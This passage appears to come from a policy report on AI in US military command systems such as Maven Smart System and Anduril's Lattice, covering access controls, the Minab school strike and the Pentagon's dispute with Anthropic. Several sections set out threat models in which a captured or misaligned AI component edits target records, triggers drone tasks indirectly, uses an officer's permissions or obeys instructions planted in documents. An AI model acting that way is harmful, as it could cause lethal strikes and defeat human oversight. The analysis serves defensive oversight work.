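IBCS controls weapons, but only those that shoot down aircraft and missiles. The Maven Smart System (MSS) covers a much wider range of military work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that AI has detected, compares the weapons that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems.

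MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military use. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main partner. Computer-vision software now draws yellow boxes around possible targets in drone video and satellite images. But Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, calls gathering the data the bigger problem. Before such software, he says, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

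### From a database row to an order

CSIS reviewed Palantir documents stating that the Maven Smart System runs on the company's standard platform. The Pentagon does not publish its settings, but Palantir's public manuals explain how the platform works for any customer.

An intelligence database might list a warehouse as a missile depot, in a table row that gives its name, position, type and the date somebody last checked it. A connector, software that links the platform to an outside source, imports the row. Other connectors might import satellite images, radar tracks and reports on the position of friendly units.

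The platform then translates everything into a common data model, which Palantir calls the ontology. A row becomes an object, a column becomes a property, and a relationship becomes a link, according to Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*. The warehouse is now an object whose "type" property is "missile depot", and it may have links to a satellite image and a list of targets. Palantir also publishes a version for defense customers, with categories that include units, targets, ammunition types, collateral concerns (people and places that a strike might harm) and "target engagement authority". The platform can therefore record who may approve a strike, and an error in that record could send a request to the wrong officer.

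According to Palantir's *Ontology architecture*, software called the Object Data Funnel updates the objects as the sources change. Users can also save a search instead of a fixed list. If an officer saves a search for every missile depot within 100 kilometers, the results will automatically include any site in that area later recorded as a missile depot, even a school recorded as one by mistake.

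Applications such as maps and planning tools display the objects. When a user wants to change an object, the application runs an "action", a set of edits with rules about who may make them. One action might add the warehouse to a target list and notify the officer who reviews the list. The change then appears in every application that uses the object, according to Palantir's *Action types*. A single action can edit up to 10,000 objects, and customers can request a higher limit.

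An action can also change a system outside the platform by sending it a message called a webhook. Palantir's *Webhooks* describes two settings. A "writeback" sends the message first, and if the outside system rejects it, the platform changes nothing. A "side effect" changes the platform's objects first and then sends the message, and the user isn't shown an error if the message fails. With a side effect, an officer in a headquarters might see that a request succeeded when it never reached the artillery. Webhook side effects are off by default, so someone has to obtain extra permissions before an action can use one.

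Outside programs can also trigger actions, according to Palantir's *Object edits and materializations*. An AI component with permission to run an action could therefore make the same changes as a person, but faster. If it changed the warehouse's type by mistake, everyone would see the new type immediately, without an analyst having to re-enter it first.

### Lattice

Anduril's Lattice, which the Army chose as the baseline for NGC2's data layer, also translates many feeds into one data model. In Lattice, an "entity" is anything of interest to an operator, such as an aircraft or a vehicle. An "object" is a stored file, whereas Palantir uses that word for a thing in the world.

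Lattice's other basic element is the task, an instruction to "a service, asset, group, or human" that can carry it out. According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, a person or program creates a task, such as asking a drone to identify a vehicle, and Lattice sends it to the drone. The drone reports its progress and then marks the task as done or failed, after which nobody can update it. Each task records which operator or program created it and which last updated it. An investigator could use this record to trace a bad instruction, but it might mislead him if an AI had been using an officer's account.

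Palantir's manuals present databases as the starting point and messages to outside systems as an addition. Assigning tasks to machines is one of Lattice's basic functions, so an AI with permission to create tasks could set a robot moving without an extra connection. However, each machine publishes a catalog of the tasks it can perform. If a surveillance drone's catalog contains no attack task, an AI should not be able to assign it one.

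Developers can also add "data services", which change the data inside Lattice and usually have no user interface. Anduril's *Building with Lattice* gives examples such as matching tracks from different sensors and using generative AI to summarize the tracks in an area. An AI data service could alter the data before any person saw it, and an operator looking at the map might not know that an AI had processed it.

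Lattice runs on many linked computers, and Anduril's *API Reference* calls the picture they share "distributed". This should help the network survive the loss of one computer, but it helps less against a false entity, because the computers are designed to pass entities to one another.

### How integration creates a hub

Engineers at a headquarters with 50 systems that all need to exchange data could connect every pair directly or connect each system to a central hub. Direct connections would require 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 links, because each system needs 49 links and each link serves two systems. A hub would require only 50. Adding a 51st system would take 50 more links without the hub and one more with it.

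Linking *n* systems directly to one another takes *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 links, so the savings grow quickly. US Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. Linking them all directly would take 15,931 links. Nobody would need every link, but even a tenth of them would be a lot of software to write and maintain.

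An intruder who takes over the hub can reach all 50 systems, while one who takes over a direct link can tamper only with the traffic between two. A single system with direct links to the other 49 would offer the same reach as the hub, but connecting every pair this way would take 1,225 links, and no military has the time or money to build that many. Most pairs would stay unconnected, and each link that did exist would have its own format and restrictions.

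The hub's connectors determine what the intruder could do through it. If 45 of the 50 only bring data in and the other five can also send instructions out, the intruder could give orders to at most five systems, but could still mislead everyone who relied on the hub's screens, whatever system they worked with. The number of data sources therefore gives some idea of how much information a platform receives, but is a poor measure of how much it can control.

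An AI component would normally have an account on the hub but would not control it. The account might give it access to three systems or all 50. Expanding that access could require only a change of settings, whereas in a headquarters without a hub, engineers would first have to build the connections.

### Users, money and management

MSS has spread quickly, and all the combatant commands now use it. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked this growth to the US war with Iran, which began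 between those two dates.

The number of data sources is harder to track. Industry sources told CSIS that Central Command's total had grown a lot since 2024. Budget documents for fiscal year 2027 mention "thousands of discrete data streams", but that figure covers the whole department, and one source may supply several streams, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a rate of growth.

The Marine Corps has widened access to Maven Smart System (MSS) through broader licenses, without adding new systems. The license it announced in September 2025 covered only certain commands, and only on the secret network, SIPRNet, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The Corps' announcement, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025), had said the license would give "all Marines" access. About 5,500 Marines used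 the system in one month the following summer. On October 1, 2026, a new license opened it to every command, including the reserves. A source told Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, that this license covers the unclassified, secret and top-secret versions. Marines can still get accounts only on the networks they are allowed to use.

Stanley said MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The department is now adding data on force readiness, supply chains and budgets, partly because the war showed that planners needed a 90-day view of their munitions. An AI that could read all of this together would learn more than it could from any one part. For example, it could use target lists to see what a commander hopes to strike and munitions stocks to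 estimate how long he can keep striking.

For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access to MSS, as part of its request of more than $2 billion for command software. According to DefenseScoop, the wider program was to receive about $240 million in 2026, and the department plans to request more than $1.9 billion for it each year from 2028 to 2031. CSIS cites a total of $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network together. These figures are separate from the value of Palantir's contract, which lets the department spend up to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, up from a ceiling of $480 million in 2024.

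The department has been less clear about who manages MSS. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a program of record by the end of September. In August the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push*). No public statement has confirmed that the department met the deadline. The new director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post by late November, a source told Vincent. The Pentagon would not say who had replaced her, so Congress and the commands don't know whom to hold responsible for a program with more than 100,000 users.

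### The war with Iran

During the first 24 hours of the war, which began on February 28, 2026, the United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before MSS. Stanley later said that the system had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures show that staff used MSS heavily in a real war, but they don't isolate its effect, because the pace also depended on the supply of aircraft and missiles and on planning before the war.

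Exercises give a clearer idea of how much labor the software saves. In the Scarlet Dragon series of 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used MSS to match the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The assessment compares the groups' output, but not how many mistakes each made or would have caught. If 20 people handle the work of 2,000, each of them has far more targets to check.

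Speed also makes the software's accuracy more important. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In the same data, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures describe older models, and the Pentagon has not published equivalent figures for the war.

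### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to *USIR260228a* (2026), an assessment by Airwars, a group that counts civilian casualties. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has blamed Iran.

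Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October 23 the Pentagon had neither published them nor set a date for doing so (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Outsiders therefore get their information mainly from unnamed officials, who may have their own reasons to blame the software or the people using it.

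*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the review described three failures. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The satellite images were also old, although commercial images from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. Finally, some staff relied too heavily on MSS. They had entered the site with other candidates, and MSS recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old or contradictory records, but it is unclear why.

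CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software or staff. If CNN's sources are right, more warnings would not be enough unless someone had the time and the duty to act on them.

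Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which might have caught the error, had also shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site.

More integration might have saved the school. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. If the two systems had shared data, the note could have appeared beside the target. But MSS also quickly carried an old database error into a strike recommendation, and its users apparently assumed that someone or something had checked it.

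MSS informed a decision that people made, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. This is a reason to take permission to edit data seriously, even when an AI isn't allowed to task anyone. A captured or misaligned AI that could change a building's type from "school" to "military facility" might cause a similar strike, with people acting within their authority at every later step.

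Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies. They could also give staff a new reason to trust the result without checking it, so somebody needs to measure how many errors they miss.

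### Dependence on Palantir

The more the Pentagon does in MSS, the harder it becomes to leave. This lock-in could let Palantir charge more or resist changes the military wants. MSS could also become a single point of failure. If a fault, a cyberattack or a contract dispute stopped it, many headquarters would lose the same tools at once, and some could not easily go back to the six to ten systems it replaced.

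The department has already had trouble replacing a much smaller part of MSS, the Anthropic language model it used. After a dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the department ordered its suppliers to remove the model. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for such models and said that installing others on classified networks took a lot of work. Palantir says its platform can work with many different models. Replacing the platform itself would probably be harder, because the data model, the actions and the applications all depend on it.

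The government owns much of MSS, but the platform under it is a commercial product. A Marine Corps message describes the system as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. Stanley has said that he would rather pay for a license than own software. Companies including Microsoft, IBM and Raytheon have worked on the program alongside Palantir, according to The Stack's *Palantir boasts of military AI target detection wins as growth surges*. The department could presumably take its data to another company, but that company would have to rebuild much of what makes the data useful.

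The budget also pays for outside companies to build applications on MSS. This gives commands more choice of tools and lets them replace bad ones. But it does little to reduce dependence on the platform, because each new application that uses Palantir's data model adds to what the Pentagon would have to rewrite if it left.

The best argument for one platform is that it can apply the same rules everywhere. If a commander decides that only certain officers may add a building to a target list, an administrator can write the rule into one action, and every application that uses the action will enforce it. Fifty separate systems would each need their own version of the rule, and some versions would probably be out of date. A Palantir manual recommends a setting that allows objects to be edited only through actions.

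Common logs are useful for the same reason. In a document on Microsoft's website, Palantir says its software automatically records when somebody made a decision, through which application, and using which version of the data. Investigators could use such a record to establish what a targeting officer saw on the morning of a strike. They could also look for an AI component that edited an unusual number of objects, which would be much harder with dozens of logs in different formats.

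These advantages depend on how each command sets up its software. Palantir recommends the stricter setting for edits but doesn't require it, and an administrator who gives an action overly broad permissions creates the same weakness in every application that uses that action. An intruder who controls the whole platform might also be able to change both the rules and the logs. Keeping a copy of the logs on a separate system that someone else controls would guard against this without giving up the common rules.

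Buying from a second company would help with prices and contract disputes, but it would not necessarily limit what a faulty AI could reach. If the Army's Lattice network and MSS exchanged data freely, a false target entered in one could appear in the other. Containing the error would require checks on the data passing between them. Staff would also need to have practiced working without MSS to cope with losing it.

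## Permissions to read, recommend and task

Two officers at the same headquarters can open the same map on the Maven Smart System (MSS), but one may only be allowed to look at it, while the other can send a drone to photograph a bridge. The difference comes from the permissions an administrator gave their accounts. An AI component gets its permissions the same way.

### The access matrix

Computer scientists describe these settings with an access matrix, which Butler Lampson set out in *Protection* (1971). It is a table with a row for each person or program and a column for each object, such as a database, a target list or a drone. Each cell lists what that person or program may do to that object. An officer's cell for a drone might contain "see position" and "assign surveillance task". If the cell is empty, the software should refuse every request the officer makes involving that drone.

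An administrator would read along an AI component's row in the access matrix to find out what it could do. She would protect a target list by reading down its column and asking why each account with access needs it. But a headquarters with 1,000 accounts and 10,000 objects would have 10 million cells, too many to fill in by hand, so administrators write rules that fill in many cells at once.

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job. Everyone with the role of "targeting analyst" gets the same permissions, and an officer who changes jobs gets a new role. This is easy to manage, but a role usually includes every permission that anyone in the job might need. If an administrator gives an AI the analyst's role so that it can sort drone video, the AI may also gain permission to edit the target list.

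Attribute-based access control instead compares facts about the user, the object and the circumstances. A rule might let an officer read a report if her clearance is high enough, her job requires it and it concerns her region. With five regions, four jobs and three levels of clearance, an administrator might need 60 separate roles to get the same result. Rules can also apply specifically to programs, for example by barring any AI from sending tasks outside an exercise. But these rules depend on accurate facts, so an AI that can change the region recorded on a report can change who may read it, and might give itself access.

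The table shows how a cautious administrator might set an AI component's rights in a targeting workflow.

| Action | Level | Cautious setting | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| View detections | Read | Only the region it works on | It learns what the force is watching |
| Label a target | Recommend | An analyst must confirm each label | The analyst accepts a wrong label |
| Rank strike options | Recommend | An officer sees every option, not only the top one | The best option appears low on the list |
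| Send a task | Task | None, or surveillance tasks only | A drone leaves an area it should be watching |
| Alter data others rely on | Depends on who or what uses the data | None | People and programs act on false records |

According to CSIS, analysts using MSS review the labels that AI puts on possible targets, and an algorithm can rank the weapons available for a strike. By that description, software performs the first three actions in the table and a person performs the fourth.

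### Whose rights an agent uses

An AI agent that answers questions for many officers can work in two ways. With delegated rights, it uses the permissions of whichever officer made the request. With a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, it uses its own permissions every time. (A delegated agent also has to prove which officer it is acting for, which is a separate problem.)

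Service accounts tend to accumulate permissions. When an officer asks a question that the agent can't answer, an administrator gives the agent access to another data source, and the next officer needs a different one. Nobody has much reason to remove access to either source afterward, because people complain about missing permissions but usually not about unnecessary ones.

US Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024. If three officers were permitted to read 60, 50 and 40 of them, with no overlap, a delegated agent could read at most 60 sources for any one request, or about a third of the total. A service account that could answer all three officers would need access to 150 sources, or 84 percent.

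The gap depends on how much the officers' access overlaps. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the sets of sources that the three may read, the service account needs the union, *A* ∪ *B* ∪ *C*, while the delegated agent gets only one set at a time. If the same 30 sources appeared in all three sets and there was no other overlap, the union would contain 90 sources. If the two smaller sets lay inside the largest, the union would contain 60, and the two designs would have the same reach. A service account therefore adds the most access where a command keeps its officers' data most separate.

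Delegation does not fully restrict what the agent can access. If the agent remembers what it read, it will have seen all 150 sources after helping each officer once, and it could use the first officer's data to answer the third. Its memory therefore has to be divided by user, as its permissions are. If the user is an administrator with access to everything, the agent has that access too.

A service account is sometimes the better choice. An agent that watches for missile launches overnight has to run without a request from an officer. If it needs only five sources, an account limited to those five gives it less access than any of the three officers' accounts would. The danger comes from using one service account for many jobs.

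### The confused deputy

A service account can also let people do things through the agent that they aren't allowed to do themselves. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He described a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, which ran on a commercial computer service. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records.

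A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a requester who lacks them. In one case, users could tell a compiler where to save a file of debugging information. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, and the compiler overwrote that file. The user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

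The compiler worked as designed, and no one had broken into it. Similarly, an officer who is allowed to read 40 sources could ask an agent with access to 150 for a summary of enemy air defenses, and the agent might draw on the other 110 without anyone intending a leak. If the agent can also send tasks, the officer might get it to move a drone that he isn't authorized to move.

Hardy's remedy was for the user to hand over the right to a file along with its name. The compiler would then have tried to write the debugging file with the user's permission, and the operating system would have refused. Delegated rights apply the same principle to an agent, but an enemy could still plant instructions in a document that the agent reads for an officer. If the agent obeyed them, it would have all of that officer's permissions.

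### How changing data can send a task

The boundaries between reading, recommending and tasking also depend on what other people and programs do with an AI's output. Suppose a headquarters sets up a rule that sends a drone to inspect any vehicle recorded as a missile launcher. An AI component is allowed to edit vehicle records but not to task anything. If it changes a truck's type to "missile launcher", the rule sends the drone. The AI has caused the flight without permission to task, and the rule might be the only sender listed in the task log.

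The harm depends on what the rule controls. A rule that sends a camera to look at a truck wastes some time, but one that passes the truck's position to an armed drone could kill the driver. An administrator who checked only the AI's own row in the access matrix would miss both possibilities. She would also have to find every program that reads the records the AI can change, and check what those programs are permitted to do.

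A recommendation can become an order in practice if people approve it without checking, and how much they can check depends partly on time. At the pace of the war with Iran, about 340 targets a day, ten officers working 12 hours each could spend about 21 minutes on each target if they did nothing else, while two officers could spend about four. A person would make each decision in both cases, but the two officers would have little time to look for an old photograph or call another unit.

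Even an AI that can only read and answer questions can influence a strike. If its summary of the buildings near a target leaves out a school, the officer reading it may never know to check for one.

One partial remedy is to store an AI's proposed labels separately from the labels that analysts have confirmed. The AI may write only to the first field, and automatic rules may act only on the second. This would prevent the AI from sending a drone by relabeling a truck. An analyst might still confirm a bad label, but would have a chance to reject it, and a log could record who confirmed it.

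### The NGC2 memo of September 2025

An early version of the Army's NGC2 network lacked several of these controls. Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies under a $100 million contract, and had it working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, signed a memo about its security. Pomerleau made the memo public in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

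BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes Chiulli as writing, "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorized user could open all the system's applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 possible flaws that still needed to be assessed.

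Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access. He also warned of insiders and accidental leaks. Pomerleau quotes his complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

Every user's row in the access matrix was therefore full. Limiting an AI agent to its user's rights would not have restricted it, because each user could already open everything. In the example of the three officers, the delegated agent could have read all 179 sources instead of 60. Without logs, investigators could not have determined afterward what it had read. The published passages concern access to applications and data, and do not establish whether any user could also have sent a fire mission.

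Anduril replied that it had already dealt with the problems during normal development and called the memo "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program". A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing security risks. The Army said it had mitigated the deficiencies.

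These replies are compatible with the memo. Reviewers are supposed to find flaws in a prototype, preferably early. Palantir's statement covers only its own platform, and a platform with no flaws in its code can still have settings that let everyone open everything. But soldiers were already using the prototype with live weapons. In a September 30 article, Anduril described soldiers firing 26 howitzer missions with it at Fort Carson, Colorado.

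The code reviews and scans that the Army has since introduced directly address the unassessed applications. Army Cyber Command's commander told Axios that it also spent a year assessing the network's defenses alongside the tests and passed its findings to the developers. The Army evidently now records at least some of what applications do, since its monitoring tools detected one behaving unusually. None of this shows how narrowly the Army has divided users' rights, which matters most for an agent that acts with those rights.

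### Crews and authentication codes

Even when a program has permission to send a fire mission, soldiers still have to load the howitzer, and they can refuse or ask questions. When an observer calls for artillery by voice, the soldiers who receive the call can challenge him to give the correct reply from a shared list of codes, which an intruder with a radio but no list wouldn't know.

With a digital message, the radio's encryption keys can show that it came from a recognized device, but not that an officer approved it. A message from an AI component using that device would pass the same check. The crew may not be able to judge the target either, since it can be 20 kilometers from their howitzer and they may see only its coordinates. Faster firing also gives them less opportunity to ask. According to Anduril's article, soldiers on the older system struggled with delays, while those using NGC2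 fired "digitally in seconds".

Uncrewed weapons have no one on board to object. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission by themselves, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision to attack. The system's design and the military's procedures require that approval, although the drone is technically able to continue without it. If an administrator or an intruder could remove the requirement by changing a setting, an AI with the right permissions might be able to as well.

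### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have the strongest separation. Only the president can order their use, and he would confirm his identity with a code. The order would include other codes for the crews to check against their own, and at least two people must act together to launch. An AI component could have every permission in MSS without holding any of those codes.

The separation is weaker for information. Satellites that detect missile launches can support both missile defense and nuclear warning, so false data could affect a president's decision even if no AI could send the order. The planned integration of joint and nuclear command systems could create more links of this kind.

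On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance presumably included a 2024 framework that forbade agencies to remove humans from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 called for a replacement policy and a classified annex, so there may be a similar rule that outsiders can't read.

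The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

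### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy for other weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and revised it in January 2023. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews. The deadline for the update was September 3, 2026, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

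The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. As Just Security notes, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

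The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has chosen. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

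Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt. The automatic mode of IBCS, the Army's air-defense network, appears to fit this exception when it protects a base from missiles. A link that automatically fired offensive missiles at enemy launch sites probably would not.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It does require rigorous testing of AI inside weapon systems, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the policy does not cover the use and specific testing of AI. But an AI in MSS that finds and ranks targets, and leaves the choice to an officer, would probably not need the senior review. Officials could treat it as ordinary software, or as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, whose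 definition allows software to identify and prioritize targets if an operator keeps control of the selection.

Bondar and Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, want to close this gap. They argue that the directive's test concerns what a system does, so it should apply to command software that selects targets and directs weapons just as it does to a drone. Their proposed definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but elsewhere they describe its scope much more widely, as any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. If an officer still ordered the strike, an AI that changed a building's type from "school" to "military facility" would fall under only the wider wording. That wording would cover the kind of harm that data permissions make possible, but it could also send dozens of ordinary applications to the same few senior officials, who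 might then review none of them carefully.

A narrower change would clarify what an operator has to select. The directive lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of target. Just Security asks whether a drone swarm may hunt the tanks one by one if they scatter before it arrives. Shared databases raise a similar problem. If an officer approves a list that updates itself and an AI later adds a vehicle, the AI has in effect selected that target. A rule limiting approval to the items on the list when the officer saw it would prevent this.

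The Senate committee's draft would put the directive's review process into law. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, a way for people to stop the system, and a central record of failures and near misses. These measures would need staff. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon had asked to cut its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, although the draft would give that office more to test. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

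## Frontier language models on US command networks since 2024

Much of the earlier AI on American command networks did a single job, such as drawing boxes around vehicles in drone video. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text and code, and the same model can then summarize a report, compare two plans, write a program or operate other software. Frontier models are the most capable large language models. Because they can attempt almost any task, what they do in a headquarters depends heavily on what the surrounding software lets them read and change.

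### Claude reaches the classified networks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first frontier AI company on classified military networks, according to CSIS. It gained access through a partnership with Palantir, which the companies announced in November 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. In July the CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's later lawsuit.

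Journalists have reported that American forces used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, and in the war with Iran. During the war, Claude helped choose and rank targets inside the Maven Smart System (MSS), according to Washington Post sources cited in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, an estimate that does not cover accuracy.

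In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a separate website where military staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. The Army was rolling it out that month, according to *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025). The site offered Google's Gemini, and by September 2026 it had added tools from OpenAI and from xAI, the maker of Grok.

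### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Negotiations to put Claude on GenAI.mil began in the fall of 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

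Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate AI's surveillance capabilities. The Pentagon replied that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Amodei said the two exceptions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military.

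Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract. The company could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Commanders have good reason to distrust a tool that its supplier could switch off during a battle, but these restrictions did not give Anthropic that ability. They limited how the Pentagon was allowed to use Claude, and removing them would not have given the model access to any more databases.

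On February 24 Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label shortly after the deadline, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The government can use the label to exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage.

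The war with Iran began the following day, and American forces entered it using a model that the Pentagon had just declared a security risk. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### The lawsuits and the replacement of Claude

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Government lawyers had backed away from the claim that the company kept secret access to its deployed models. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people can't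 fully inspect. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk. It also held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This second exclusion alone keeps Claude out of the department's systems, whatever happens to the first.

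On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

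Within hours of the blacklisting, before any court had ruled on it, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after protests. Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have also reached agreements for classified networks.

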